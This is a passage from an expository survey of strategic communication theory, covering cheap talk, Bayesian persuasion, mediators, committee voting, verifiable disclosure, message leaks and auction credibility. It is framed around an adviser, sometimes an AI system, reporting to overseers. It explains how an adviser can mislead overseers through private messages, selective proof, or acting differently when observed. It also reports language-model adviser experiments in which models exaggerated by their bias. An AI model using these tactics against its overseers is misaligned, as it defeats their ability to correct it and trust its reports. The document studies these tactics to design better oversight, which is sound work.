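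Combining channels can help even if the overseers are identical. Suppose both biases are 1/4, so neither private nor public messages alone can convey anything. The adviser announces "outside" if the wear is below about 0.02 or above about 0.93, and "inside" otherwise. After "outside", it privately tells the budget officer whether the wear is very low or very high. The safety officer, who hears only "outside", assumes the wear is probably very high and orders many inspections. An adviser that sees moderate wear therefore can't get two low settings by pretending the wear is tiny. The officers' total error falls from 0.167 to 0.141.

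A visible meeting with secret contents can have the same effect. In Goltsman and Pavlov's example, a firm meets its lender only when business is very good or very bad, and tells the lender which. Shareholders can see that they are meeting but not what the firm says.

Goltsman and Pavlov prove that combined messages are better for the adviser than public ones when one overseer's bias is close enough to zero and the other's is nonzero and between −1/2 and 1/2. For some pairs of biases, though, private messages are the best possible arrangement. Goltsman and Pavlov also looked for gains from combining channels in Farrell and Gibbons's two-state model and found none.

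### What a mediator adds

A *mediator* in this theory is a neutral party that receives the adviser's report in secret and then privately recommends an action to each overseer. It doesn't know the state and cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but everyone trusts it to apply a known rule. Goltsman and Pavlov use the *revelation principle*, which implies that a suitable mediator can reproduce the outcome of any system of messages. Therefore, no arrangement of cheap talk can do better than the best mediated outcome.

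The mediator adds noise. The safety officer with a bias of 1/4, for example, learns nothing from the adviser in private. Under the best rule, the mediator recommends a setting of 1 if the adviser reports wear above 5/6. If the adviser reports less, the mediator recommends 2/3 nine times out of ten and 1 the rest of the time, so one in three recommendations of 1 is a false alarm. When the recommendation is 1, the officer therefore estimates the wear at 0.75, and adding the bias of 0.25 gives the recommended setting.

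Without the false alarms, an officer who learned that the wear was above 5/6 would choose 1.17, which is so high that an adviser who saw wear of 0.85 would rather understate it. With the false alarms, an adviser who sees wear of exactly 5/6 is indifferent between settings of 2/3 and 1, and an adviser who sees any other wear has no reason to misreport. The officer's error falls from 0.083 to 0.0625. Since the adviser can still tell an unbiased budget officer everything, 0.0625 is also the total error, which is lower than in any row of the table above.

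The adviser could not add this noise itself, because nothing would make it randomise honestly when it preferred one of the two settings. The gain here comes from the mediator's commitment to its rule. Goltsman and Pavlov show that longer conversations in which the overseers take part can replace the mediator when neither bias exceeds 1/2 and both are in the same direction.

With moderate biases in the same direction, separate mediators who do not coordinate are best. With opposite biases, linking the messages can help. If the biases cancel exactly, the best rule is to publish the truth. In between, for example with biases of 1/40 and −11/40, a public statement with private detail can do better than any mediator restricted to purely public or purely private recommendations. The best rule for that case is unknown.

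*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies a different situation, in which several parties each have private information and each choose an action. In one example, firms set prices and each knows only its own demand. If prices exceed marginal cost, the firms cannot credibly announce their demand to each other in public. A mediator can sometimes make honest reports possible by giving a firm that admits to low demand information about its rivals, but only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. If the firms' private information is about their costs instead, no mediator can help.

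In Dai and Merotto's model, informative mediation never leaves any of the firms worse off. This result does not account for customers, and one of the model's motivating cases is rent-setting software that pooled data from competing landlords. A mediator that helps people speak honestly to each other might therefore harm others outside the conversation.

### Persuading half a committee

So far each overseer has chosen a separate action. When overseers vote, the adviser may need to persuade only some of them. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) shows that this can make private lies believable.

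Suppose that 101 co-owners vote on restarting the plant. Each wants to vote yes only if the chance that it is safe exceeds one half. The prior chance is 34%, so with no information they all vote no. The adviser wants a restart whether or not the plant is safe. If the plant is safe, the adviser tells everyone so. If it is unsafe, the adviser picks 51 co-owners at random, tells them "safe", and tells the other 50 the truth.

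A co-owner who hears "safe" can't tell whether the plant is safe or the adviser has picked them to deceive. Out of 100 such plants, 34 are safe, and this co-owner hears "safe" about all of them. Of the 66 unsafe plants, the co-owner hears "safe" about 33. Bayes' rule gives

P(safe | "safe") = 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.66 × 51/101) ≈ 0.505.

This is just enough for a yes vote, so the restart passes every time. In general, if the prior is *p* and the adviser needs a fraction *q* of the votes, the posterior is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). With *q* close to 1/2, a prior of 1/3 rises to about 1/2. A three-member committee is harder to exploit because the adviser must persuade two-thirds of it, which requires a prior above 0.4. An adviser who needs to persuade only one listener in ten, like a job applicant who wants a single offer, could succeed with a prior just above 0.09.

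The strategy requires private messages, because a public "safe" would reach everyone whether or not the plant was safe and leave the belief at 34%. The strategy also relies on the adviser's indifference to surplus votes. If the plant is unsafe, the adviser gains nothing by deceiving the other 50 co-owners, and its honesty towards them makes "safe" informative.

Salcedo's voters care only about whether their own vote suits the state, and by that standard the adviser helps them slightly. On average 66.7% of their votes are correct, compared with 66% if they all vote no. But the group's decision is right only 34% of the time, compared with 66% without the adviser, because the co-owners who learned the truth are always outvoted when it matters.

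Private messages to part of an audience can also leave most listeners well informed. In a version of the model with graded actions and squared losses, an adviser that cares only about the overseers' few highest actions can mislead a small random group and tell everyone else almost exactly what the state is. If the audience is large enough, this works however biased the adviser is, whereas an adviser that cared about every overseer could tell them nothing if its bias were above 1/4.

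### When every vote might count

Du and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about private messages. In their model, a committee chair publicly chooses a test of a proposal's effects and privately sees the result. The chair then either drops the proposal or accepts a small loss to put it to a vote, and can send messages to the members before they vote. Each member has a small chance of voting at random.

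Because of these random votes, any member's vote could be decisive. A chair who has decided to propose therefore always gains from raising each member's chance of voting yes, and will privately send each member the message that raises it most. The members know this, so they learn nothing from the messages except that the chair wants the proposal to pass. For any given test, a public message can produce every outcome that private messages can.

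Public messages can do more only if two members are what Du and colleagues call *conflicting allies*. Each of them would support the chair in some circumstances that the chair likes, but never in the same circumstances as the other. (The result applies when payoffs change linearly with the state. Having such a pair makes a strict gain possible, but whether there is one also depends on the prior and on the cost of proposing.)

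Suppose the proposal is a trade bill and θ, which is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, measures how much it favours producers over consumers. If the bill passes, the chair gains θ, a member who sides with producers gains θ − 0.6, and a member who sides with consumers gains 0.4 − θ. The bill needs only one of the two members' votes. These numbers come from Du and colleagues, who treat the cost of proposing as negligible.

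The chair would like to pass every bill with θ above 0. But the average θ of those bills is 0.5, which is too low for the producers' member and too high for the consumers' member, so both would vote no. With private messages, the chair does best by proposing only bills with θ above 0.2. Their average θ is 0.6, which is just high enough for the producers' member to accept them.

With public messages, the chair can choose a test that sorts the bills above 0 into two groups. The middle group runs from 0.15 to 0.65 and averages 0.4, which satisfies the consumers' member. The remaining bills, from 0 to 0.15 and from 0.65 to 1, average 0.6, which satisfies the producers' member. The chair announces which group the bill is in, wins one vote either way, and so has no reason to lie. In private, the chair would tell the consumers' member that the bill is in the middle group and the producers' member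 that it is in the other group, and neither would believe the chair.

The chair's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.25. The producers' member's payoff falls from 0 to −0.05, while the consumers' member's rises from −0.08 to −0.05. Together the members lose 0.10 instead of 0.08, and they would have lost nothing if the chair had never proposed a bill. The public message is honest and gives the members more information, but the chair uses it to pass bills that would otherwise have failed.

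When the chance of random votes shrinks towards zero, this advantage survives only if the proposal could win enough votes at two values of θ but not at some value between them. In a large committee, two conflicting allies may make no difference because the other members' votes decide the outcome.

The disagreement with Salcedo depends on what an extra vote is worth. If Salcedo's co-owners occasionally voted by mistake, an adviser with an unsafe plant would want more than 51 supporters as insurance. The adviser would then tell everyone "safe", and nobody would believe it. But the hundredth vote would be worth very little, so even a slight downside to each extra lie might bring back something like Salcedo's strategy. Deceiving a randomly chosen bare majority therefore seems most plausible when the audience is large and the adviser gains nothing from a bigger win.

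Unlike in the other two models, the adviser in Goltsman and Pavlov's model doesn't always want to push an overseer in the same direction. The adviser wants spending to match the wear, so it can be honest in private with a budget officer who wants roughly the same. The chair in Du and colleagues' model also cares about the state, but has already acted on that concern by deciding to propose. After that, the chair wants every member to vote yes, so no common interest remains to support honesty in private.

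### True statements that leave every voter worse off

Even a true public statement can harm everyone who hears it. Suppose three department heads vote on a plan that will benefit one of their departments, and each department is equally likely to be the one. The favoured department will gain 3 and the other two will lose 2 each. With no information, each head expects to lose 1/3 and votes no.

An adviser who wants the plan to pass now publicly names one of the two losing departments, chosen at random. The heads of the other two departments each see an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 2, an average gain of 1/2, so they vote yes. The plan passes every time by two votes to one, and each of the three heads loses 1/3 on average. If the adviser had named the winner instead, the other two heads would have rejected the plan.

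Schnakenberg (2015), in *Expert advice to a voting body*, proves that an expert can use cheap talk to lower the expected payoffs of all voters under any voting rule that allows cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Schnakenberg (2017), in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting*, applies similar reasoning to interest groups that craft different messages for different winning coalitions, and finds that their lobbying leaves legislators worse off on average. In *Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers* (Jeong, 2017), an expert's message can lead voters to ignore their private information and vote as the expert wishes, even though they know about the expert's bias.

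Limiting what an adviser can say may protect voters better than changing who hears it. In *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, Schnakenberg (2017) compares three remedies: allowing only a yes-or-no endorsement, encouraging competition between experts, and having voters consider one dimension of a proposal at a time. None eliminates harmful persuasion, but the yes-or-no endorsement prevents the worst of it and still lets useful information through. In the example of the three departments, an adviser who could only endorse or oppose the plan would always endorse it, so the heads would learn nothing and vote it down.

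## Advice that can be proved and advisers bound by a known policy

An organisation can also restrict an adviser by demanding proof. Suppose the engineering adviser holds a signed inspection certificate that shows whether the project is safe. As before, the adviser can withhold the certificate but cannot forge one, and both officers know that the adviser has one.

### Who has to prove what

If the safety officer takes silence as a sign of danger and stops work, an adviser with a safe project will produce the certificate. An adviser with an unsafe project might as well say nothing, since proof of danger would stop the work too. Either way the officer learns the state. The same demand works on the adviser that public messages could not discipline, the one that wants both the safety officer and the site director to think the project safe. Each of them can insist on proof of safety, in private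 or in public, and an adviser that cannot supply it gives the answer away. (This depends on the officers knowing that a certificate exists. An adviser that might have nothing to show can stay silent without revealing much.)

More generally, an overseer can get the truth in private if the adviser would want that overseer to recognise at least one of the two states. The overseer assumes the other state until the adviser proves otherwise. This fails only if the adviser wants the overseer to be wrong in both states.

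Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, showed that part of what Farrell and Gibbons found for cheap talk no longer holds when the adviser can prove its statements. Mutual discipline, in which an adviser is honest in public but would be honest with neither officer in private, no longer occurs. With provable statements, an adviser that would be honest with neither officer in private must want both to be wrong whatever the facts, so it has no reason to be honest in public either. Mutual subversion, in which the adviser reveals everything to both officers in private but not in public, becomes possible even with two states.

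Suppose the adviser values continued work at 1 if the project is safe and 3 if it is unsafe, and values the repair fund at 3 if the project is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. When the adviser talks to each officer privately, the safety officer demands proof of safety before letting work continue, and the budget officer demands proof of danger before releasing the fund. If the project is safe, the adviser shows proof of safety to the safety officer and says nothing to the budget officer, who correctly concludes that the project is safe. If the project is unsafe, the adviser shows proof of danger to the budget officer and says nothing to the safety officer, so both officers again learn the truth.

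When disclosure is public, the officers cannot read silence as an admission of both danger and safety. If they read it as danger, an adviser with a safe project keeps quiet, giving up continued work (worth 1) to get the fund (worth 3). If they read it as safety, an adviser with an unsafe project keeps quiet for the mirror-image reason. A reading in between can be even worse. With a 20% prior and the earlier thresholds of 25% for stopping work and 10% for releasing the fund, an adviser again gets both benefits by never showing the certificate. Together they are worth 4, while private honesty would have earned it 1.

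Koessler finds that the adviser is always better off reporting in public when mutual subversion occurs, so an adviser that offers to make all its reports public may not be offering to be more honest. Koessler also stresses that such results depend on overseers drawing the same conclusion from the same unexpected public message. If the safety officer could read a public silence as danger while the budget officer read it as safety, public honesty would survive. The thresholds matter too. If the budget officer released the fund only above a 50% chance of danger, both officers could read silence as a 30% chance. The adviser would then lose both benefits by staying silent, so it would produce the certificate.

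### Proof that covers several possibilities

Proof does not guarantee full disclosure, because an adviser can sometimes prove something true but vague. Titova (2021) studied an adviser that wants approval regardless of the state and can make only verifiable statements. The overseers learn everything they need in the equilibrium that is worst for the adviser, but in the best one, the adviser does as well as if it could commit to a disclosure policy in advance.

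For example, suppose a plan could follow any of 100 equally likely designs, of which 30 are safe, and the overseer approves if the chance of safety is at least one half. The adviser can prove that the design is on a given list whenever it is. It makes a list of all 30 safe designs and 30 unsafe ones, and if the design is on the list, it proves only that. The overseer knows this policy and approves, since the chance of safety is exactly one half. An adviser with a safe design has no reason to prove more, because it already has approval. An overseer who treated every vague proof as an admission of danger would learn everything, but that is a separate equilibrium, and the theory does not determine which one the parties will reach.

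Private channels make persuasion with verifiable facts more powerful. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) shows that a challenger can win by revealing different verifiable facts to voters with opposing preferences, even if the status quo is exactly what the median voter wants.

In a small example, a proposal favours either the north or the south and has six equally likely versions: N1, N2 and N3 favour the north, and S1, S2 and S3 favour the south. It needs the votes of one northerner and one southerner, each of whom votes yes only if the chance that it favours their own region is at least 75%. If the proposal is N1, N2, N3 or S1, the challenger proves to the northerner that it is one of these four. If it is S1, S2, S3 or N1, the challenger proves to the southerner that it is one of those four. Both voters approve N1 and S1, so the proposal passes a third of the time. It could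 never pass if the challenger had to address both voters in public, because the chances that it favours the north and the south would then add up to 100% and could not both be at least 75%.

Titova concludes that publicising all political advertisements would help voters collectively make the right choice. The opposite happened with the two officers. The challenger needs voters to hold different beliefs, which a public record prevents, whereas the engineering adviser got everything it wanted from officers who shared the same uncertainty.

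### Choosing the rule in advance

An adviser bound by a known policy doesn't need proof to be believed, because the overseers know the rule that produces its messages. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%, and 30 defendants in 100 are guilty. A fully revealing investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 defendants, knowing that half of them are innocent.

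Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's possible beliefs average out to the prior. The prosecutor therefore aims to provide just enough evidence to convict, which leaves the judge thinking guilt is exactly 50% likely when convicting and certain of innocence when acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication could do better for the prosecutor, given the same preferences and prior. Commitment also rules out babbling, because the prosecutor's policy determines what each message means.

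Now suppose there are two overseers and 100 plans, of which 30 are safe. Overseer A approves a plan if its chance of being safe is at least 0.5, and overseer B approves it if that chance is at least 0.75. The adviser wants approvals and values one from A as much as one from B.

With private messages, the adviser can treat each overseer separately. It tells A "safe" about all 30 safe plans and 30 unsafe ones, so A's belief that such a plan is safe is 30/60 = 0.5. It tells B "safe" about the 30 safe plans and only 10 unsafe ones, so B's belief is 30/40 = 0.75. With a public message, the adviser has to pick one of these standards. If it uses A's, it gets 60 approvals, all from A. If it uses B's, A is convinced as well, and it gets 40 approvals from each.

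| Adviser's rule | A approves | B approves |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | 60 plans, 30 of them unsafe | 40 plans, 10 of them unsafe |
| Public message aimed at B | 40 plans, 10 of them unsafe | 40 plans, 10 of them unsafe |
| Public message aimed at A | 60 plans, 30 of them unsafe | None |

The adviser therefore aims at B, and A's wrong approvals fall from 30% of all cases to 10%, while B's stay at 10%. A benefits from B's higher standard. But if A's approval is worth *a* times as much as B's, aiming at A earns 60*a* and aiming at B earns 40*a* + 40, so the adviser switches to A once *a* exceeds 2. A then makes as many mistakes as in private, and B approves nothing, not even the 30 safe plans.

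Even so, B loses nothing by B's own standards. An overseer with a threshold of 0.75 considers one wrong approval as bad as three right ones are good, so 30 right and 10 wrong approvals are worth exactly as much as rejecting every plan. The private messages were worthless to A for the same reason. In this example, the public message leaves A better off or unaffected, and B no better or worse off. The only people who might lose are those outside the exchange who would have benefited from the safe plans that B rejects.

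The adviser, however, can never gain from losing its private channels. If one public message were best for it, it could commit to sending everyone that message privately, and the overseers would respond as they would in public. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, conclude for this reason that the adviser's best private payoff is at least as high as its best public one. The argument fails with cheap talk, because nothing would hold the adviser to that commitment.

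### Which approvals coincide

The private rules above determine how many unsafe plans the adviser calls "safe" to each overseer, but not whether those plans are the same for each overseer. This matters if the adviser's payoff depends on the combination of approvals. *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies this problem in general.

If a plan needs both approvals, the adviser does best by misleading A and B about the same 10 unsafe plans. Then 40 plans go ahead, the same number as with a public message. If either approval is enough, the adviser does best by misleading A about 30 unsafe plans and B about a different 10. Then 70 plans go ahead, compared with 60 under the best public message. Requiring public messages therefore protects most against an adviser that needs to convince only one of several overseers. An organisation could get the same protection by requiring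 every overseer to agree.

Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate the first pattern with a seller whose product may be bad. Each extra sale is worth more to the seller than the last, so whenever the seller recommends a bad product to a sceptical buyer, it also recommends the product to every more trusting buyer. This assumes that the buyers don't show each other their messages, since one leak from the most sceptical buyer can make the scheme fail.

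A committee member's vote changes the result only if the others are evenly enough split, so members who care about the group's decision should consider how likely the plan is to be safe in that event. Suppose a third overseer, C, who approves plans that are at least 0.4 likely to be safe, joins A and B, and a plan needs two votes. A public message would target A, the middle member, and would pass 60 plans, 30 of them unsafe. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, point out that this wastes evidence on the easiest member to convince, who would have approved with less.

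Private messages allow the adviser to vary the winning coalition:

- For the 30 safe plans, it recommends approval to C and A in 24 cases and to A and B in 6.
- For the 70 unsafe plans, it recommends approval to C and A in 30 cases, to C and B in 2, and to nobody in 38.

Every "approve" message now goes to exactly two members, so each of their votes is decisive. A receives it for 30 safe and 30 unsafe plans, B for 6 safe and 2 unsafe, and C for 24 safe and 32 unsafe. All three therefore meet their thresholds, and 32 unsafe plans pass instead of 30.

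The gain here is small compared with the gain from Salcedo's co-owners, who passed every unsafe plan because they cared only about whether their own vote was right. Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Pivotal persuasion*, also find a limit on private messages when voters personally lose something by voting for the adviser's choice. Private channels make that choice more likely to win, and the voters who lose least are the most likely to support it when it is wrong. But it cannot win every time unless at least one voter would have chosen it without persuasion if deciding alone.

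The advantage of private messages in committees depends on correlating them. Chan, Li and Wang note that public persuasion was best in an earlier model by Wang, in which each voter's private signal was drawn independently. An AI system whose sessions share no memory may be closer to Wang's case than one that keeps track of what it has told everyone. This is a guess, because sessions that see the same documents could still coordinate through them.

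### Does a trained model have commitment?

An adviser limited to cheap talk may welcome a public channel, because that may be the only way to be believed. An adviser committed to a known policy never needs one, so its overseers would have to impose it. It does not always matter which kind of adviser a language model resembles. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) estimates that, with one listener who has two actions and a large number of possible states, commitment benefits the adviser for roughly 75% of possible preferences and makes no difference for the rest.

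In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) assume that each AI developer commits to a "conversation rule", which specifies how its system continues any conversation. They compare this to fixing a model's weights and deploying it. The user then learns the rules and responds as well as possible. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) makes the same assumption, because users can try different models after deployment and learn how helpful each one is. It also distinguishes account-based models, which can treat users differently according to their profiles, from anonymous ones, which know only the prompt. A developer can therefore fix a model's weights and still tailor its messages, since the user's identity can be one of the inputs to the rule.

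Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue instead that cheap talk is the right model, because language-model advisers speak after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. The disagreement is partly about whether the listener knows the adviser's policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge sees how the prosecutor designed the investigation. A user cannot read a model's policy from its weights and can only sample its behaviour, which reveals the policy only if the model acts the same way when the stakes are real. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises a similar problem for learned advisers in general: an adviser can announce a respectable policy and follow an exploitative one unless listeners share information about its reputation.

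Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested eight models as advisers in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one message. The researchers scored the messages from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information). In cheap-talk theory, the maximum score is between 0.18 and 0.53, depending on the bias. Seven of the models averaged 0.82 to 0.96, and the researchers left out the eighth because it often ignored the required format. The models typically reported the state plus their bias. A listener who knew this could subtract the bias and recover the state, but one who took the message at face value would be off by the full bias, as the adviser wanted.

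With squared losses, a committed adviser would reveal everything, because vagueness adds to its own losses and cannot shift the listener's action in its favour on average. The models came close to revealing everything, but this isn't clear evidence against cheap talk. Instructions to maximise their payoff had almost the same effect as instructions to be honest, so a general habit of stating numbers explains the results at least as well as commitment does. The models with stronger reasoning could also play the cheap-talk strategy when prompted. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, they named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, compared with at most 0.5% for the other models.

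Trained advisers may also depart from the cheap-talk predictions for reasons unrelated to honesty. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a theoretical study of advisers that learn by reinforcement, finds that payoffs can exceed those of the best equilibrium even when the two sides disagree.

None of these works settles the question, and what follows is an inference from the definitions. Commitment requires more than fixed weights, because a model with fixed weights can still follow the rule "send whichever message benefits me most in this case", as a cheap-talk adviser does. Someone must also have chosen the rule based on how listeners would respond to the rule as a whole. Training could do this if it rewarded a model for results after its listeners had adjusted to its habits. If training instead rewards each message according to how a fixed set of raters responds, it favours any exaggeration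 those raters believe, as in cheap talk. A developer that tests for such exaggeration and retrains the model to remove it would bring the model closer to commitment, but to a rule that suits the developer, which may have interests of its own.

Overseers can get something close to commitment without resolving any of this. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their results still hold if the adviser privately sees the outcome of its investigation and can withhold it, provided the listener knows which investigation it chose and the adviser cannot forge the outcome. They point to clinical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone. An AI system that registered its tests in advance and attached logs it could not alter would meet the same conditions. Its reports would be credible but not necessarily candid, because it could still choose a test that 30 of the 70 unsafe plans would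 pass.

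## What overseers gain by comparing messages

Overseers who cannot demand proof from an adviser can still compare what it told them. If a budget officer and a safety officer do this, they can spot a contradiction, but not a falsehood the adviser told them both.

If an adviser expects two officers to compare its private messages in full, those messages work much like a single public message, because both officers will see both texts. Like publicity, comparison can therefore produce mutual discipline, but also subversion.

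Allowing overseers to compare messages constrains an adviser less than requiring them to do so. Goltsman and Pavlov point out that any outcome that is possible when the overseers cannot talk to each other remains possible when they can, because they may send each other uninformative messages. If the officers ignore each other, the adviser can go on writing as if in private. This could easily happen in practice. Neither officer gains when the other makes a better decision, so neither has much reason to compare messages, and officers with conflicting interests might misquote the adviser. An organisation that wants comparison to work like public disclosure would need to make it routine and have the officers exchange the adviser's original messages instead of summaries.

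### One leaked message

Haghtalab and colleagues study how much an adviser who commits in advance to a messaging rule loses if some of its private messages leak to other listeners. In their example, a seller who knows whether a product is good or bad privately advises three buyers.

The buyers differ in how cautious they are. The first will follow a recommendation as long as the seller is no more likely to send it for a bad product than for a good one. The second will follow it only if the seller is at most half as likely to send it for a bad product, and the third only if the seller is at most a thousandth as likely. Each sale brings in 1, and making *s* items costs 0.5 × √*s*, so the seller's profit is 0.5 from one sale, 1.29 from two and 2.13 from three.

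Under the best private rule, the seller recommends every good product to all three buyers. The seller recommends a bad product to the first buyer alone 50% of the time, to the first two 49.9% of the time, and to all three 0.1% of the time, and earns about 0.9 on average from it.

The seller recommends every good product to the third buyer, so "don't buy" can only mean that the product is bad. If the third buyer shows the other two this message, they won't buy the product either. This happens for 999 in 1,000 bad products, so the seller's average payoff from a bad product falls to about 0.002. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a single leak can break a rule of this kind whenever the listeners are not all equally easy to persuade.

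In this case the buyers learn almost everything from one message, but only because the seller did not expect them to see it.

### Advisers that plan for leaks

The best private rule is fragile because the seller never says "don't buy" about a good product, so that message reveals that the product is bad. Haghtalab and colleagues fix this by having the seller randomly withhold some recommendations of a good product. If the product is good, the seller flips a separate coin for each buyer and recommends it only on heads. If the product is bad, the seller follows the old rule a quarter of the time and otherwise recommends it to nobody.

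Suppose the first buyer hears "buy" and then learns that the third heard "don't buy". If the product is good, this pair of messages has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. If the product is bad, the probability is 1/4 × 99.9%, or just under 25%. The first buyer still buys, because he only requires that the messages be no more likely for a bad product than for a good one. The same holds for any other single leak. The seller's payoff from a bad product falls to about 0.22, a quarter of what it was, but a single leak no longer eliminates it.

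The coin flips are a general method, but the seller has a better option in this example. It could give up on the third buyer and publicly recommend every good product and half of the bad ones to the other two. They would follow this advice, and no leak could affect it because it is already public. The table compares the seller's average payoffs under these rules and under full honesty.

| Seller's rule | Bad product, no leak | Bad product, third buyer's message leaks | Good product, no leak |
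|---|---|---|---|
| Best private rule | 0.90 | 0.002 | 2.13 |
| Coin flips | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Public message for the first two buyers | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.29 |
| The truth to everyone | 0 | 0 | 2.13 |

If more than about 43% of products are good, a seller that expects a leak does better by telling the truth than by using either the coin flips or the public message. Below that share, the public message is the best of the three for the seller. The prospect of one leak can therefore make a seller honest, or it can just lead the seller to mislead its buyers in public.

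The seller's loss is a poor measure of what the buyers gain. Under the best private rule, the advice is worth nothing to the buyers, because each is only just willing to follow it. With the coin flips, it is worth a quarter as much to each buyer as full information would be, even though the seller holds back half of its good recommendations. With the public message, it is worth half as much as full information to the first buyer and nothing to the other two.

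Haghtalab and colleagues' general results also concern the sender's loss. Suppose there are *n* listeners, each of whom might see *k* leaked messages. The loss is measured as the ratio of the sender's best private payoff to its best payoff from a rule that survives any such leaks. If each extra person persuaded is worth more to the sender than the last, as in the example, this ratio can grow in proportion to 2^*k* until it reaches roughly *n*, at which point the sender may do no better than it would in public. With 1,000 listeners, that could take only about ten leaks each, since 2^10 is 1,024. If each extra person is worth less than the last, the ratio grows only in proportion to *k*.

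These figures assume the leaks that hurt the sender most, and random leaks do less damage. Suppose that one of the three buyers, chosen at random, shows everyone their message. Under the best private rule, the first buyer's message reveals nothing because it always reads "buy". The seller can make the third buyer's message equally uninformative by never recommending anything to that buyer, and it loses almost no sales of bad products by doing so. It then keeps at least about two-thirds of its private payoff from bad products. Overseers who can make only a few comparisons should therefore choose them carefully. In this example, they should look at the message sent to the most sceptical buyer, unless the seller has prepared for this.

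An adviser who can't commit to a rule for sending messages may find it harder to adapt when co-owners compare them. Salcedo's adviser got an unsafe plant restarted by telling 51 of its 101 co-owners, picked at random, that it was safe and telling the rest the truth. If each co-owner also read one randomly chosen co-owner's message before voting, about half of the 51 would find that a colleague had heard the truth, and the restart would fail. The adviser could instead lie to about 72 co-owners, so that about 51 would still see two "safe" messages. But the adviser can't know who will read whose message, so each extra lie would make a restart more likely. An adviser bound by no rule would therefore lie to all 101, and nobody would believe the message. The plant would stay shut, and the group's decision would be right 66% of the time instead of 34%.

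### Lies with an innocent explanation

The officers and the buyers could compare only what the adviser had told them. Comparing messages helps overseers more when the adviser misreports something they collectively know. Auctions are a simple case, because the auctioneer tells bidders about each other's bids.

In a sealed-bid *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders can safely bid what the item is worth to them, because a winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. Suppose the bids are 10 and 6. An honest auctioneer charges the winner 6, but a dishonest one tells the winner that the other bid was 9 and charges 9. The winner has no reason to object, since 9 is a plausible bid, and the loser sees only that someone else got the item.

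Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auctioneer's deviation from the rules *safe* if whatever each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is *credible* if the auctioneer cannot profit from any safe deviation. They cite an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting customer the full amount of his mailed bids, even when the next bid was much lower. They also quote a trade newsletter on online advertising, which reported that some exchanges raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. According to the newsletter, the advertisers and the websites selling the space could not know whom the exchange was cheating unless they compared their data.

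*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, a 2021 experimental paper, predicts that bidders who expect the auctioneer to overcharge will bid as if they had to pay their own bids, and that some will stay away. An honest auctioneer who cannot prove their honesty would then lose the advantages of the second-price format.

Two bidders can expose the lie by talking to each other once. If there were a third bidder who offered 4, the winner and the bidder who offered 6 could talk and still not be sure they had been lied to, because the third might have bid 9. Publishing the price would not expose the lie either because, as Akbarpour and Li note, each losing bidder may believe that another loser made the second-highest bid. A public summary of private reports can therefore be false without anyone being able to tell from their own report.

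Changing an auction's rules can make it unnecessary to compare messages. In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays their own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by lying about the others. In an *ascending auction*, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Akbarpour and Li show that this format can also remove the incentive to lie, even if the auctioneer speaks to each bidder separately by telephone. The auctioneer could invent rival bids to push the price up, but the last real bidder might then drop out. If the auctioneer has set the best minimum price, this risk is enough to deter false bids.

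Both solutions have drawbacks. First-price bidders have to guess how far below their true valuation they can bid, and ascending auctions take many rounds. Akbarpour and Li prove that a revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays cannot be credible, take sealed bids and make truthful bidding safe all at once.

Cryptography can partly get around this. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes an earlier two-round design that is credible and makes truthful bidding safe, provided very high valuations are rare enough. It then studies auctions in which any buyer can send a message to all participants, so communication no longer has to pass through the auctioneer.

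Public communication still leaves room for private dealing. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) notes that bidders can verify a public announcement but may be unable to rule out that the seller has already offered one of them a secret deal. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) raises a similar concern that an auctioneer that promised to refuse certain prices might later return under an alias or through a delegate. An adviser that writes to all of its overseers on a shared list could also deal privately with some of them if it has other ways to reach them.

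### How many people have to compare

*A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) measures how many participants must pool their information to detect a broken rule. Each participant knows what they reported and what they received. A group can detect a deviation if the announced rule could not have produced the group's results from its members' reports, whatever the other participants reported. The *auditability index* is the smallest number such that, for every possible deviation, some group of at most that size can detect it. The table gives the worst-case index for *N* participants.

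| Procedure | Auditability index |
|---|---|
| First-price auction | 2 |
| Second-price auction | *N* |
| Majority vote (*N* odd) | (*N* + 1)/2 |
| School places by immediate acceptance | 2 |
| School places by deferred acceptance | *N* |

If the auctioneer in a first-price auction gives the item to a lower bidder, that bidder and the highest bidder can together prove it. If the auctioneer in a second-price auction invents a bid, the winner needs to hear from every other bidder to prove it, because any of them could have made that bid. In a majority vote among 101 co-owners, 51 must reveal their votes to show that the announced result was wrong. Grigoryan and Möller prove that no voting rule that treats all voters alike has a lower worst-case index than majority voting.

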